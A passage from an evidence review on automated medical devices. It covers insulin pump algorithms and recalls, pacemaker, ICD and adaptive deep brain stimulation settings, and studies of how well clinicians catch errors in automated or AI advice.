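The Omnipod 5 has weaker evidence in this group. In *Automated insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (2025), time in range rose from 45% to 66%, again with one severe low, but there was no control group. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomized trials and found that time in range rose by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day, almost twice the gap in the Tandem trial. The ten trials had only 786 participants combined, and small trials often give larger effects than big ones.

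Nearly all commercial systems still depend on the user to announce meals, which is why engineers call them "hybrid" closed loops. Users sometimes forget to do so or misjudge how much they will eat. A system could infer from rising glucose that a meal has started, but insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly, so the dose would come late. If the rise had another cause, the dose might also be wrong. The July 2026 review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* ranks detecting unannounced meals among the hardest remaining problems.

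Some trials have nevertheless run without having wearers enter their meals. CamAPS HX, an app developed at Cambridge, uses a mathematical model to predict glucose and works out the wearer's insulin sensitivity itself. According to the 2026 review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, 26 adults on dialysis used the app for 20 days and their conventional treatment for another 20. Their glucose was in range 53% of the time with the app and 38% with conventional treatment. One episode of severe hypoglycemia occurred during the automated period, while the algorithm wasn't running.

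There is less evidence in type 1 diabetes. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a January 2026 paper, describes a camp where 16 adolescents tried each of three versions of an open-source system for three days. They counted carbohydrates with one, gave a rough meal size with another, and did not announce meals with the third. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% with all three. These results are excellent, but nine supervised days at a camp are little evidence of how well the system would work for teenagers eating unsupervised, and the trial was too small to detect differences between the versions.

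### Whether periodic review needs a clinician

Few people propose that clinicians approve each dose. The usual alternative is periodic review of the pump's settings. This review matters most for pumps that do not adapt as the iLet does. Most pumps do not, according to *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery* (Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues, 2025). But software that can choose the doses might also be able to choose the settings.

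The ADVICE4U trial tested this in 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes. They used pumps together with glucose sensors, but no algorithm controlled the dosing. Every three weeks for six months, each participant got new settings. For half of them the settings came from specialist physicians, and for the other half from the DreaMed Advisor, an AI-based program. Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) gives the results:

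| | Algorithm | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Severe diabetes-related events | 0 | 3 |

The algorithm was "noninferior", meaning that any disadvantage was smaller than a margin the researchers had set in advance. The difference in time below 54 mg/dL was about four minutes a day. The three severe events, two episodes of low blood sugar and one case of ketoacidosis, are too few to show that the algorithm was safer.

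ADVICE4U held the algorithm to a higher standard than ordinary care would. Tyler and Jacobs (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, note that clinicians typically adjust insulin only every several months. The trial's physicians were diabetes experts who adjusted doses eight or nine times in half a year. A program that matches them could plausibly outperform a busy clinic just by reviewing doses more often, though the trial didn't test that.

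There is also no single correct expert answer for the program to match. In *Adjustment of insulin pump settings in Type 1 diabetes management*, Nimri, Oron and colleagues asked 17 physicians from 11 countries to recommend pump settings from patients' records. The size of their changes to the base rate differed between physicians by 17% on average, while the program's recommendations differed from the physicians' by 12%. If a patient's settings depend this much on which specialist reviews them, the specialist's agreement is a fairly loose safety check.

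ADVICE4U is limited evidence for removing clinician review. The 2025 review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* points out that the developers did not fully disclose how the algorithm works, and the trial covered only one type of treatment in young people. The trial also compared two ways of calculating an adjustment, so it does not show whether someone should approve the adjustment before it takes effect. US regulation treats such programs as aids that recommend adjustments, and Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* lists one product type specifically for healthcare professionals.

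A later trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), supports the same conclusion, although it did not test a closed-loop pump. Among 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, an AI-based program did no worse than senior endocrinologists.

Unsworth and colleagues found no benefit from a mealtime dose calculator that adapted to its users, who were adults on injections. Their time in range barely differed from that with an ordinary calculator. The October 2026 review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that users accepted 79% of the adaptive calculator's doses and 94% of the ordinary one's, and that they reduced the adaptive doses by more. These changes may have made good doses worse or protected users from bad ones, but the analysis included only 33 people, too few to show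 which.

Kovatchev's group worked with automated pumps and gave part of the review to the patient. Each person could test a change on a "digital twin", a computer model of how their own glucose responds to insulin, before making it. University of Virginia's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026) describes a six-month trial with 72 people, in which the software also adapted its recommendations to their data. The university had reported in 2025 that time in range rose from 72% to 77%. These participants were already doing well and had the patience to run simulations of their own meals.

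A human reviewer need not be a doctor. At Stanford, diabetes educators reviewed children's glucose data remotely every week under a written policy that let them change doses by up to 10 to 20%, or by one unit. *Insulin dose adjustment policy for certified diabetes care and education specialists* describes this approach as safe and effective. The policy limits the error possible in a single change, much as the cap on a pump does.

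Shao, Scheideman and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, propose dividing the work according to the software's confidence. High-confidence recommendations would take effect automatically and be logged, while a clinician would check uncertain or unusual cases. This would save a great deal of time, and it suits the two children on the iLet, whose doses stayed at the maximum for long periods. But it depends on the software reporting low confidence when its recommendations are unreliable. An algorithm given plausible but false glucose readings would make a wrong recommendation with high confidence, and the recommendation would take effect without a clinician checking it.

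### Leaks, false readings and a drained battery

The largest recent recalls of pumps and sensors were for faults of that kind or for faults that involved no dosing decision. The FDA did not attribute any of them to the algorithm choosing a bad dose. This is only partly reassuring, because a slightly wrong dosing rule, like a hearing aid that misclassifies scenes too often, might never count as a malfunction.

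In March 2026 Insulet began recalling Omnipod 5 Pods in which a small tear in the internal tubing let insulin leak inside the Pod. By April 17 the company had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. The leak sometimes set off no alarm. This is a particular problem for an automated pump, because an algorithm that subtracts active insulin may be subtracting insulin that never reached the body.

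Reviewing each dose would not have found the fault, since each command was reasonable and the log would show the pump carrying it out. A reviewer watching live might have noticed glucose failing to respond and told the patient to change the Pod, but the alert is meant to do the same, and a patient with a fingerstick meter can also detect the problem. Periodic review would come weeks after the emergency. Only the manufacturer could connect the injuries to particular production lots. The recall covered 1,240,115 Pods in 49 lots, according to RegDataLab (2026), which copies FDA records. That is about one reported serious injury per 2,600 Pods. A clinic with twenty users goes through about 2,400 Pods a year, so it would expect about one such injury a year even if every Pod came from a recalled lot.

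A separate recall in May 2026 concerned a tear just above the skin, with 24 serious injuries and no deaths by May 20. The FDA notes that leaking insulin can wet the skin and has a smell, so the wearer had the best chance of noticing the leak. A clinician could not detect either sign from a glucose chart. The recall included older Omnipods as well as the Omnipod 5, so the leak was unrelated to automatic dosing.

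The deadliest of these cases involved some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which showed glucose as lower than it was. The recall affected about 3 million sensors. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. An earlier count in HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* included about 60 injuries and no deaths in the United States.

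According to the FDA, the danger was that people who believed the false low readings would eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. These deaths are therefore not evidence that automated dosing killed anyone. But the same sensors can send readings to connected devices, and a pump that received a false low would cut back insulin, as would a patient or a clinician approving each dose from the same screen. A fingerstick test would expose the error, and Abbott advised patients to do one whenever readings did not match their symptoms. At a periodic review, a clinician might notice that HbA1c was higher than the sensor data implied, but probably months too late. Abbott's monitoring found the pattern after hundreds of people had been hurt.

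A falsely high reading is more dangerous in the short run for someone on insulin. In 2024 Abbott warned that inaccurate readings from some Libre 3 sensors could lead to severe low glucose. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) reports two injuries and no deaths. The same checks apply as for false lows, but there is less time to make them.

In February 2024 Tandem released a new version of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. Some pumps shut off earlier than their users expected, which stopped the insulin. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April, and 85,863 recalled devices.

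The Control-IQ algorithm had not malfunctioned, and having a clinician approve every dose would not have prevented any of the injuries. Periodic review might have revealed an unexplained shutdown in one patient's data. Tandem had better opportunities to catch the problem, since it could have tested the app's effect on the battery before release and monitored battery life across its users afterwards. Tandem started the recall five weeks after the release, but its first corrected version did not fully work. It released another version in August, and in October it was still telling customers to uninstall and reinstall that version, according to the FDA's record.

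Medtronic found that, because of gravity, its MiniMed pumps deliver too much insulin when they are higher than the infusion site and too little when they are lower. The February 2026 recall entry for the 780G model alone covers 453,144 pumps, according to RegDataLab. The FDA put it in a less serious class than the other recalls of 2026. Neither individual nor periodic review is likely to catch this problem, because the log records the intended dose, not the amount delivered. Laboratory testing by the manufacturer is the obvious way to find it. The closed loop offers some protection, even if nobody knows the cause. If a pump on a high shelf delivers a little extra insulin overnight, the sensor detects the fall in glucose and the algorithm holds back the next doses.

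## Implanted heart and brain stimulators: limits set by a clinician, review prompted by alerts

Pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and some brain stimulators also adjust themselves with no clinician present, and the patient can't remove them as they could a hearing aid or an insulin pump. Most of this automation follows fixed rules and does not learn. Pacemakers and defibrillators sense the heart's electrical signals and treat by preset rules, as AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues explain in *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (2026). The adaptive brain stimulation that the FDA approved for Parkinson's disease in 2025 works by comparing a brain signal with one or two thresholds. A stimulator that keeps learning what its patient needs is still a research goal, according to the US government's BRAIN Initiative.

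### What a pacemaker or defibrillator changes by itself

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses down a wire, called a lead, when the heart's own beat is too slow. In many models the pacing rate rises with activity. Suppose a clinician sets a lower rate of 60 beats a minute and an upper rate of 130. When the patient climbs the stairs, a motion sensor triggers faster pacing, perhaps 105. The rate returns to 60 when she sits down. A bumpy bus ride may also set off the sensor, but it can't push the pacing rate above 130.

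Some pacemakers also adjust their output, the strength of each pulse. A pulse that is too weak produces no heartbeat, and one that is stronger than necessary wastes the battery. At intervals, the pacemaker lowers the voltage in steps until a pulse fails, gives a stronger backup pulse, and then sets the output some way above the lowest voltage that worked. In an invented example, that voltage is 0.75 and the rule doubles it, so the output is 1.5 volts. Because the energy in a pulse rises with the square of the voltage, this uses a quarter of the energy of a fixed 3 volts. If scar tissue around the lead later raises the minimum to 1.25 volts, the pacemaker moves to 2.5 volts without anyone approving the change. The setting changes with the patient, like the Omnipod's base rate, but the pacemaker keeps using the same rule.

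Pacing can also respond to feedback from the heart. AbuBaha and colleagues summarize the BIOSync CLS trial, which tested this "closed-loop" pacing in 127 people with repeated fainting. Within two years, 22% of those with it fainted again, compared with 68% of those without it. The trial supports the treatment as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the feedback.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart for dangerously fast rhythms. It can try to interrupt one with a burst of rapid pacing or a shock. A clinician can't approve each shock beforehand, because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds. Instead, the clinician chooses in advance how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device starts treatment.

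A clinician can review a shock from an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) only after it happens, but good settings can prevent unnecessary ones. In the MADIT-RIT trial of 1,500 patients, about 20% of those with conventional settings received treatment they didn't need, compared with about 4% of those whose ICDs had a higher trigger rate or a longer delay. The higher rate also cut the risk of death by more than half (hazard ratio 0.45). ADVANCE III compared two delays in 1,902 patients. ICDs that waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 gave 5.1 inappropriate shocks per 100 patients a year, against 11.6 for ICDs that waited for 18 out of 24, and the longer wait did not increase fainting or deaths.

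### From scheduled visits to alerts

Clinicians used to review these implants only periodically, usually every few months, by reading the device's memory in the clinic with an external programmer. Patients can now send the same data from home on a schedule (remote interrogation). In remote monitoring, the device also sends an alert when a specified event occurs, such as a new arrhythmia or a damaged lead, so clinicians can review by exception, checking the data when an alert arrives.

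The main evidence comes from randomized trials, which Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues (2026) summarize in the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement*. The TRUST trial, published in 2010, assigned 1,339 people with ICDs to either four clinic checks a year or daily automatic transmissions. Remote monitoring roughly halved the number of visits without increasing deaths, strokes or surgical procedures. The median time from a first arrhythmia to a clinician's response was one day with remote monitoring, compared with 35.5 days with clinic checks.

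Most of that difference comes from the visit schedule. Visits four times a year are 91 days apart, so if an arrhythmia starts at a random time, the next visit is about 45 days away on average. Some patients come in sooner because they have symptoms. For arrhythmias without symptoms, the median wait in the clinic group was 41.5 days, close to the 45 days expected from the schedule alone.

The other trials in the Japanese statement point the same way, though they measured different things:

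| Trial | Patients | Implant | Main result with remote follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREFER (2009) | 897 | Pacemaker | Earlier detection of events |
| COMPAS (2011) | 538 | Pacemaker | Fewer visits and earlier detection |
| CONNECT (2011) | 1,997 | ICD | Median of 4.6 days from event to clinical decision, against 22 |
| ECOST (2012) | 433 | ICD | Inappropriate shocks in 5.0% of patients over 27 months, against 10.4% |
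| EVOLVO (2012) | 200 | ICD | 35% fewer emergency visits |
| IN-TIME (2014) | 716 | ICD | Fewer deaths, but no fewer visits for heart failure |
| At-Home (2020) | 1,274 | Pacemaker | Clinic visits safely reduced to one every two years |

Faster detection is the best-supported finding, because trials found it with both pacemakers and ICDs and with equipment from two manufacturers. The effect on survival is less certain, because IN-TIME, with 716 patients, is the only trial in the list with fewer deaths among its main findings. ECOST shows one way early review can help even though nobody approves a shock. An alert about atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, or about electrical noise from a failing lead gives the clinic time to treat the cause or change the settings before the ICD mistakes either for a lethal rhythm.

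How often a stable patient must visit the clinic now depends largely on the device's remote connection. International guidance from 2023 makes remote monitoring the standard of care. According to Varma (2023), in *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management*, it also recommends alert-based follow-up, in which clinicians evaluate a patient only when an alert makes it necessary. This requires a reliable, continuous and automatic connection, and randomized trials have tested only one manufacturer's system for this kind of follow-up. If a clinic still wants a fixed interval, the longest in the trials above is two years, in At-Home, which included only pacemakers. Many of the new recommendations rest on expert opinion rather than formal studies.

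In *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices*, an international survey, 77% of respondents still combined clinic visits with remote follow-up for pacemakers, and 82% did so for ICDs.

### Too many alerts, and none at all

Watanabe and colleagues report that one manufacturer's worldwide database held 3,004,763 alerts from 11,624 patients, or about 258 per patient. Atrial fibrillation caused more than 60% of the alerts from pacemakers. A first episode can be important because the patient may need a drug to prevent a stroke. But doctors learn nothing new from repeated alerts if they already know that the patient's arrhythmia is permanent.

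Clinics can turn off such repeats. Varma describes a core set of ICD alerts for shocks, low batteries and possible faults in the device or lead. These produced about one alert per patient per year, so a clinic with 1,000 patients would receive about four per working day. *Remote Monitoring* (Maines, Tomasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effort at an Italian hospital that stopped scheduled transmissions from implanted heart monitors and kept only the alerts. However, someone might switch off an alert that a patient later needs. The manufacturer Biotronik reduces this risk by not letting clinics disable or downgrade some of the most serious alerts.

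Even with fewer alerts, remote follow-up takes staff time. The 2023 guidance calls for at least three full-time staff per 1,000 patients. If each works 1,800 hours a year, that is at least 5.4 hours per patient per year. Staff spend some of this time enrolling patients, restoring lost connections and billing, which a count of avoided clinic visits leaves out.

Under the guidance, clinics should respond to the most urgent alerts within one business day, since most can't do so around the clock. An alert on Friday evening may therefore wait until Monday. This delay is acceptable only because the ICD treats the emergency on its own, and the clinician decides whether its settings should change. Patients need to know that nobody is monitoring their heart in real time. Otherwise, someone who feels faint on a Saturday might wait for the clinic to call.

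A missing alert can be more dangerous than an unnecessary one, because a clinic that relies on alerts alone can't tell a disconnected patient from a healthy one. Varma, citing research from 2015, reports that remote monitoring had not been activated on 50% of the devices capable of it. Other patients lose the connection later, for example because of a problem with a phone or home transmitter.

Daily transmissions make this easier to spot, because the clinic or manufacturer can notice when they stop. TRUST and four of the other trials used a system that transmits every day. Some older implants need the patient to send the data by hand, so a missed transmission may mean only that the patient forgot. The results of those five trials don't automatically apply to these implants. The 2023 guidance asks manufacturers to alert patients and clinics when a connection is lost.

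### How a brain signal moves the current

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from thin leads in the brain. The usual form, continuous stimulation, keeps the current at the level the clinician has set, but the patient's condition changes. Stiffness and slowness return as each dose of the drug levodopa wears off, a period patients call "off" time. At other times, too much stimulation or medication can cause involuntary movement, called dyskinesia.

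The adaptive version adjusts the current to follow these swings. The same leads pick up the combined electrical rhythm of nearby brain cells at 8 to 30 cycles a second, often called beta activity. This rhythm tends to strengthen with slowness and stiffness and to weaken when medication works. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes two ways the Medtronic implant can use it.

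In dual-threshold mode, the clinician sets an upper and a lower threshold for the signal and an upper and a lower limit for the current. Suppose the signal thresholds are 100 and 200 units, and the current limits are 2.1 and 3.0 milliamps (mA), the averages in the main trial:

- Before his morning tablet, a man's signal rises to 260. This is above the upper threshold, so the current climbs, over a couple of minutes, towards 3.0 mA.
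- The tablet starts to work and the signal drops to 150. The current stays where it is.
- By mid-morning the signal is at 80, so the current falls, over about five minutes, towards 2.1 mA.

The current can't go outside the range of 2.1 to 3.0 mA, whatever happens to the signal. The single-threshold mode raises the current when the signal is above one threshold and lowers it when the signal is below, typically moving between the limits in a quarter of a second. According to the FDA, neither mode uses machine learning. A patient who feels worse can press "pause" on a handheld controller, which returns the implant to a fixed current the clinician chose.

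Medtronic had already built the feature into implants on the market but left it disabled in the United States. After the FDA approved it on February 20, 2025, clinics could turn it on by software, without new surgery, in people who had received their implants years earlier. A clinician still has to set the limits and thresholds for each patient.

### What ADAPT-PD found

The approval rested on one trial, ADAPT-PD, in people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Its main group had 68 participants, and another 17 had a newer type of lead. Clinicians spent up to two months adjusting each adaptive mode. Participants who found both modes acceptable then used each at home for a month, in random order.

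*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of participants met the goal in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode. Meeting the goal meant losing less than two hours a day of "good" time, when symptoms are under control without troublesome dyskinesia, compared with continuous stimulation, so participants could meet it even if they had less good time than before. The investigators changed the threshold for success after the trial because the FDA had found a statistical flaw in the original, so the result could no longer be formally tested.

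In dual-threshold mode, good time rose by an average of 1.3 hours a day and "off" time fell by 1.6 hours. The FDA considered both changes clinically significant, but not the single-threshold gains of 0.6 and 0.7 hours. Quality of life did not change meaningfully in either mode. All participants knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and they kept the diaries themselves, so some of the improvement could be a placebo effect.

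The analysis also left out many of the people for whom the adaptive modes had not worked. Of the 85 people enrolled, 12 had no usable brain signal at the first screening. In the main group, clinicians could set up single-threshold mode for 43 people and dual-threshold mode for 46. Eight people found single-threshold mode unacceptable and six found dual-threshold mode unacceptable, because it controlled their symptoms less well or caused side effects. With these people included, the success rates fall to 64% and 79%. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the exclusion of 34% of the 68 participants to intolerance or a poor signal. The FDA's records show that some of them left for other reasons, such as travel, so intolerance and poor signals account for less than 34%.

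Of the 45 people in the main group who reached the home phase, 44 chose to continue with an adaptive mode. Going back to continuous stimulation would have meant leaving the study, which may have encouraged some to stay. Koeglsperger and colleagues add that patients were almost as likely to choose an adaptive mode that gave them less good time as one that gave them more. The patients may have valued something the diaries missed, such as steadier symptoms, or liked the idea of the newer treatment.

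While the adaptive modes were being set up, 39 of 70 participants (56%) had at least one side effect related to stimulation, compared with 4 of 85 in the preceding weeks on their old settings. The side effects were usually worse Parkinson's symptoms or dyskinesia. Changing the settings of a continuous stimulator could also have caused side effects, but the trial had no comparison group whose continuous stimulation was readjusted. Most problems resolved after reprogramming or a pause. In an optional extension, one participant had a fall and a spinal fracture that the investigators linked to the device.

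The published paper concludes that adaptive stimulation is "tolerable, effective, and safe". But the FDA found that the trial was too limited to show definitely whether the adaptive modes work better than continuous stimulation, and approved them as an option for carefully selected patients.

Clinics that offer adaptive deep brain stimulation can expect extra work at the start. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) followed eight patients in Berlin who used the commercial system. The patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits (range 4 to 13) before they had satisfactory settings or gave up. One found the visits too burdensome for the expected benefit. Six of the eight stayed on the adaptive mode. Automation may save visits later, but no large trial has compared the total time that adaptive and conventional stimulation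 take.

### When the approved range no longer fits

A clinician approves a range for both the pacemaker and the brain stimulator, and each device selects values within its range. A hearing aid has only an upper limit on its output, but these implants also need a lower limit. A pacemaker that slowed to 20 beats a minute could kill a patient who depends on it, and a brain stimulator whose output dropped too low could leave someone unable to get out of bed.

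The width of the range also limits how far the device can wrongly change the current. In Berlin the final ranges averaged 0.58 mA, so a completely misleading signal could move the current by only about that much. A narrower range is therefore safer, but it leaves less room for the automation to help, and a range of zero width is the same as continuous stimulation.

Approving a range is as safe as approving each value only if the patient can tolerate every value in it at any time, but clinicians don't always choose the limits that way. Busch and colleagues recommend testing the upper limit when medication has worn off and the lower limit when it is working, because that is when the device should use each one. These limits suit the patient as long as the brain signal is right, but a wrong signal may lead the device to deliver the highest current when medication is at its strongest.

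In one patient in Berlin, walking produced electrical artifacts that looked like strong beta activity, and the device raised the current in response. Dyskinesia can have the same effect, creating a dangerous loop in which the movements raise the signal, the device raises the current, and the extra current makes the movements worse. The upper limit on the current stops the escalation, but the patient may stay at that limit. The team lowered the limit, took the signal from the side of the brain with fewer artifacts, and made the device wait longer before responding. For patients like this, the team advises also testing the upper limit while medication is working.

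The range or the thresholds can also become outdated. At the first follow-up visit in Berlin, the current was stuck at its upper or lower limit on 6 of the 16 treated sides of the brain, because the thresholds didn't match the signal at home. On three sides, the signal drifted over several days, and the clinicians had to keep changing the thresholds. Koeglsperger and colleagues expect periodic reassessment to be necessary because medication changes and the disease progresses. One man's original settings did stay suitable for long periods, according to Parkinson's News Today's *Adaptive DBS consistently eased Parkinson’s symptoms in man, 61*, but his device followed a different brain rhythm, called gamma.

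Suppose a doctor raises a patient's levodopa dose, and the patient now needs only 1.8 mA at midday. The device can't reduce the current below his lower limit, which is still 2.1 mA, so he has dyskinesia every afternoon even though the algorithm is working as designed. A chart showing the current at its lower limit all afternoon would reveal the problem, as with the two children whose insulin pumps stayed at their maximum dose. A rule could flag any patient whose current stays at one limit for most of several days. It would also catch badly chosen thresholds, which need a clinician's attention too.

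Until someone adds such a rule, the patient has to notice the problem. The FDA relies heavily on this. Its recommendations include regular visits during at least the first two months, prompt access to extra appointments, and teaching patients and caregivers to recognize too much or too little stimulation. The pause button helps only if the patient connects the symptoms with the device, which may be difficult for someone with memory problems. People who can't operate the controller and have nobody to help them should not have the implant.

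Heart implants can detect some of these changes themselves. If a lead starts to fail, its electrical resistance may move outside the normal range and trigger an alert. But an alert is unreliable when it depends on the same limit that has become wrong. For example, a woman's ICD treats rhythms above 190 beats a minute, and her cardiologist prescribes a drug that slows her dangerous rhythm to 170 without stopping it. The ICD no longer treats the rhythm, and it sends no alert unless someone has also programmed it to record slower ones. Remote monitoring shows a month with no episodes, and her next routine visit could be a year away. The cardiologist who prescribes the drug is best placed to prevent this, by asking the device clinic to check the 190 limit on the same day.

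## What happens when clinicians review automated decisions

A clinician who reviews the data from a patient's pump or stimulator can still miss a problem. Most of the evidence on how well reviewers catch software's mistakes comes from studies of diagnosis, in which researchers show clinicians a program's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how many errors the clinicians miss. They miss many, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it.

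### Wrong advice, planted on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each scan a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious it looks. They also saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

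| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, with 12 of 40 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. Anyone who copied all 40 suggestions would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced readers did better than the fake software, and only by about one point. Real software is wrong much less often. If it were wrong on one scan in 100, and the very experienced readers behaved as they did here, their review would lower the score from 99% to 82%.

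That calculation is a harsh measure of the radiologists' performance. The categories leave room for judgement, so some of their errors would have made no difference to a patient, and no patient's care depended on their answers. The experiment also included no readings without advice, so we can't tell whether the wrong suggestions made the radiologists less accurate than they would have been working alone.

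An eye-tracking study published in July 2026 did make that comparison, having ten NHS breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had failed to mark when they worked alone, and 39% when they used the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers' eyes rested on these scans less often and for less time. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so 39% is not an estimate for ordinary screening. The result is still a warning about review by exception, because a missing prompt seems to make people look less carefully.

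Software can also be consistently wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to review written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Two cases had no AI predictions and six did. For three of those six, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

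Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. It could show, for example, that the model was responding to an old person's thin bones, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. The biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw heatmaps, and the small difference from those who didn't could easily be due to chance.

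Explanations also made little difference in a study without planted errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and an explanation.

Newer trials test fluent written advice from large language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's real recommendations, and the rest could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% with the real recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference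 of 14 points after adjustment.

That average covers all six cases. If the advice did no harm on the three cases where it was correct, the average loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss may have been larger still among doctors who read the advice.

Clinicians who agree with a wrong suggestion would sometimes have made the same mistake without it, though. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched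 it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The hard cases misled both the doctors and the software, so much of the agreement would have happened anyway.

Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, as they could in a real clinic, and the research team includes someone from the company that makes the assistant.

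Doctors also follow bad advice from people. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice misled doctors about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A second clinician who makes a recommendation before the first has formed a view may therefore be no safer than software.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and a little more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which researchers could do little better than guess which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

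### When a pair beats its better member

A reviewer can also overrule software that was right. To account for both kinds of mistake, researchers compare the person alone, the software alone, and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments, whose participants ranged from doctors to paid online workers. On average, the person and software together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone.

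The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. Where people did better than the software, the pair outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the better one. Where the software did better, adding a person cost 0.54. One group of researchers saw both patterns with the same experimental design and equally accurate software:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
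| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell the software's good advice from its bad advice only if they are good at the task themselves.

Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative. The same team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers that AI agents found and read. Again, pairs did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35, although the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. Pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. These comparisons are exploratory,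 and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

The results in medicine are similar. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 American doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors trained in using language models scored 71.4% if they had access to one, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources. The model alone still outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

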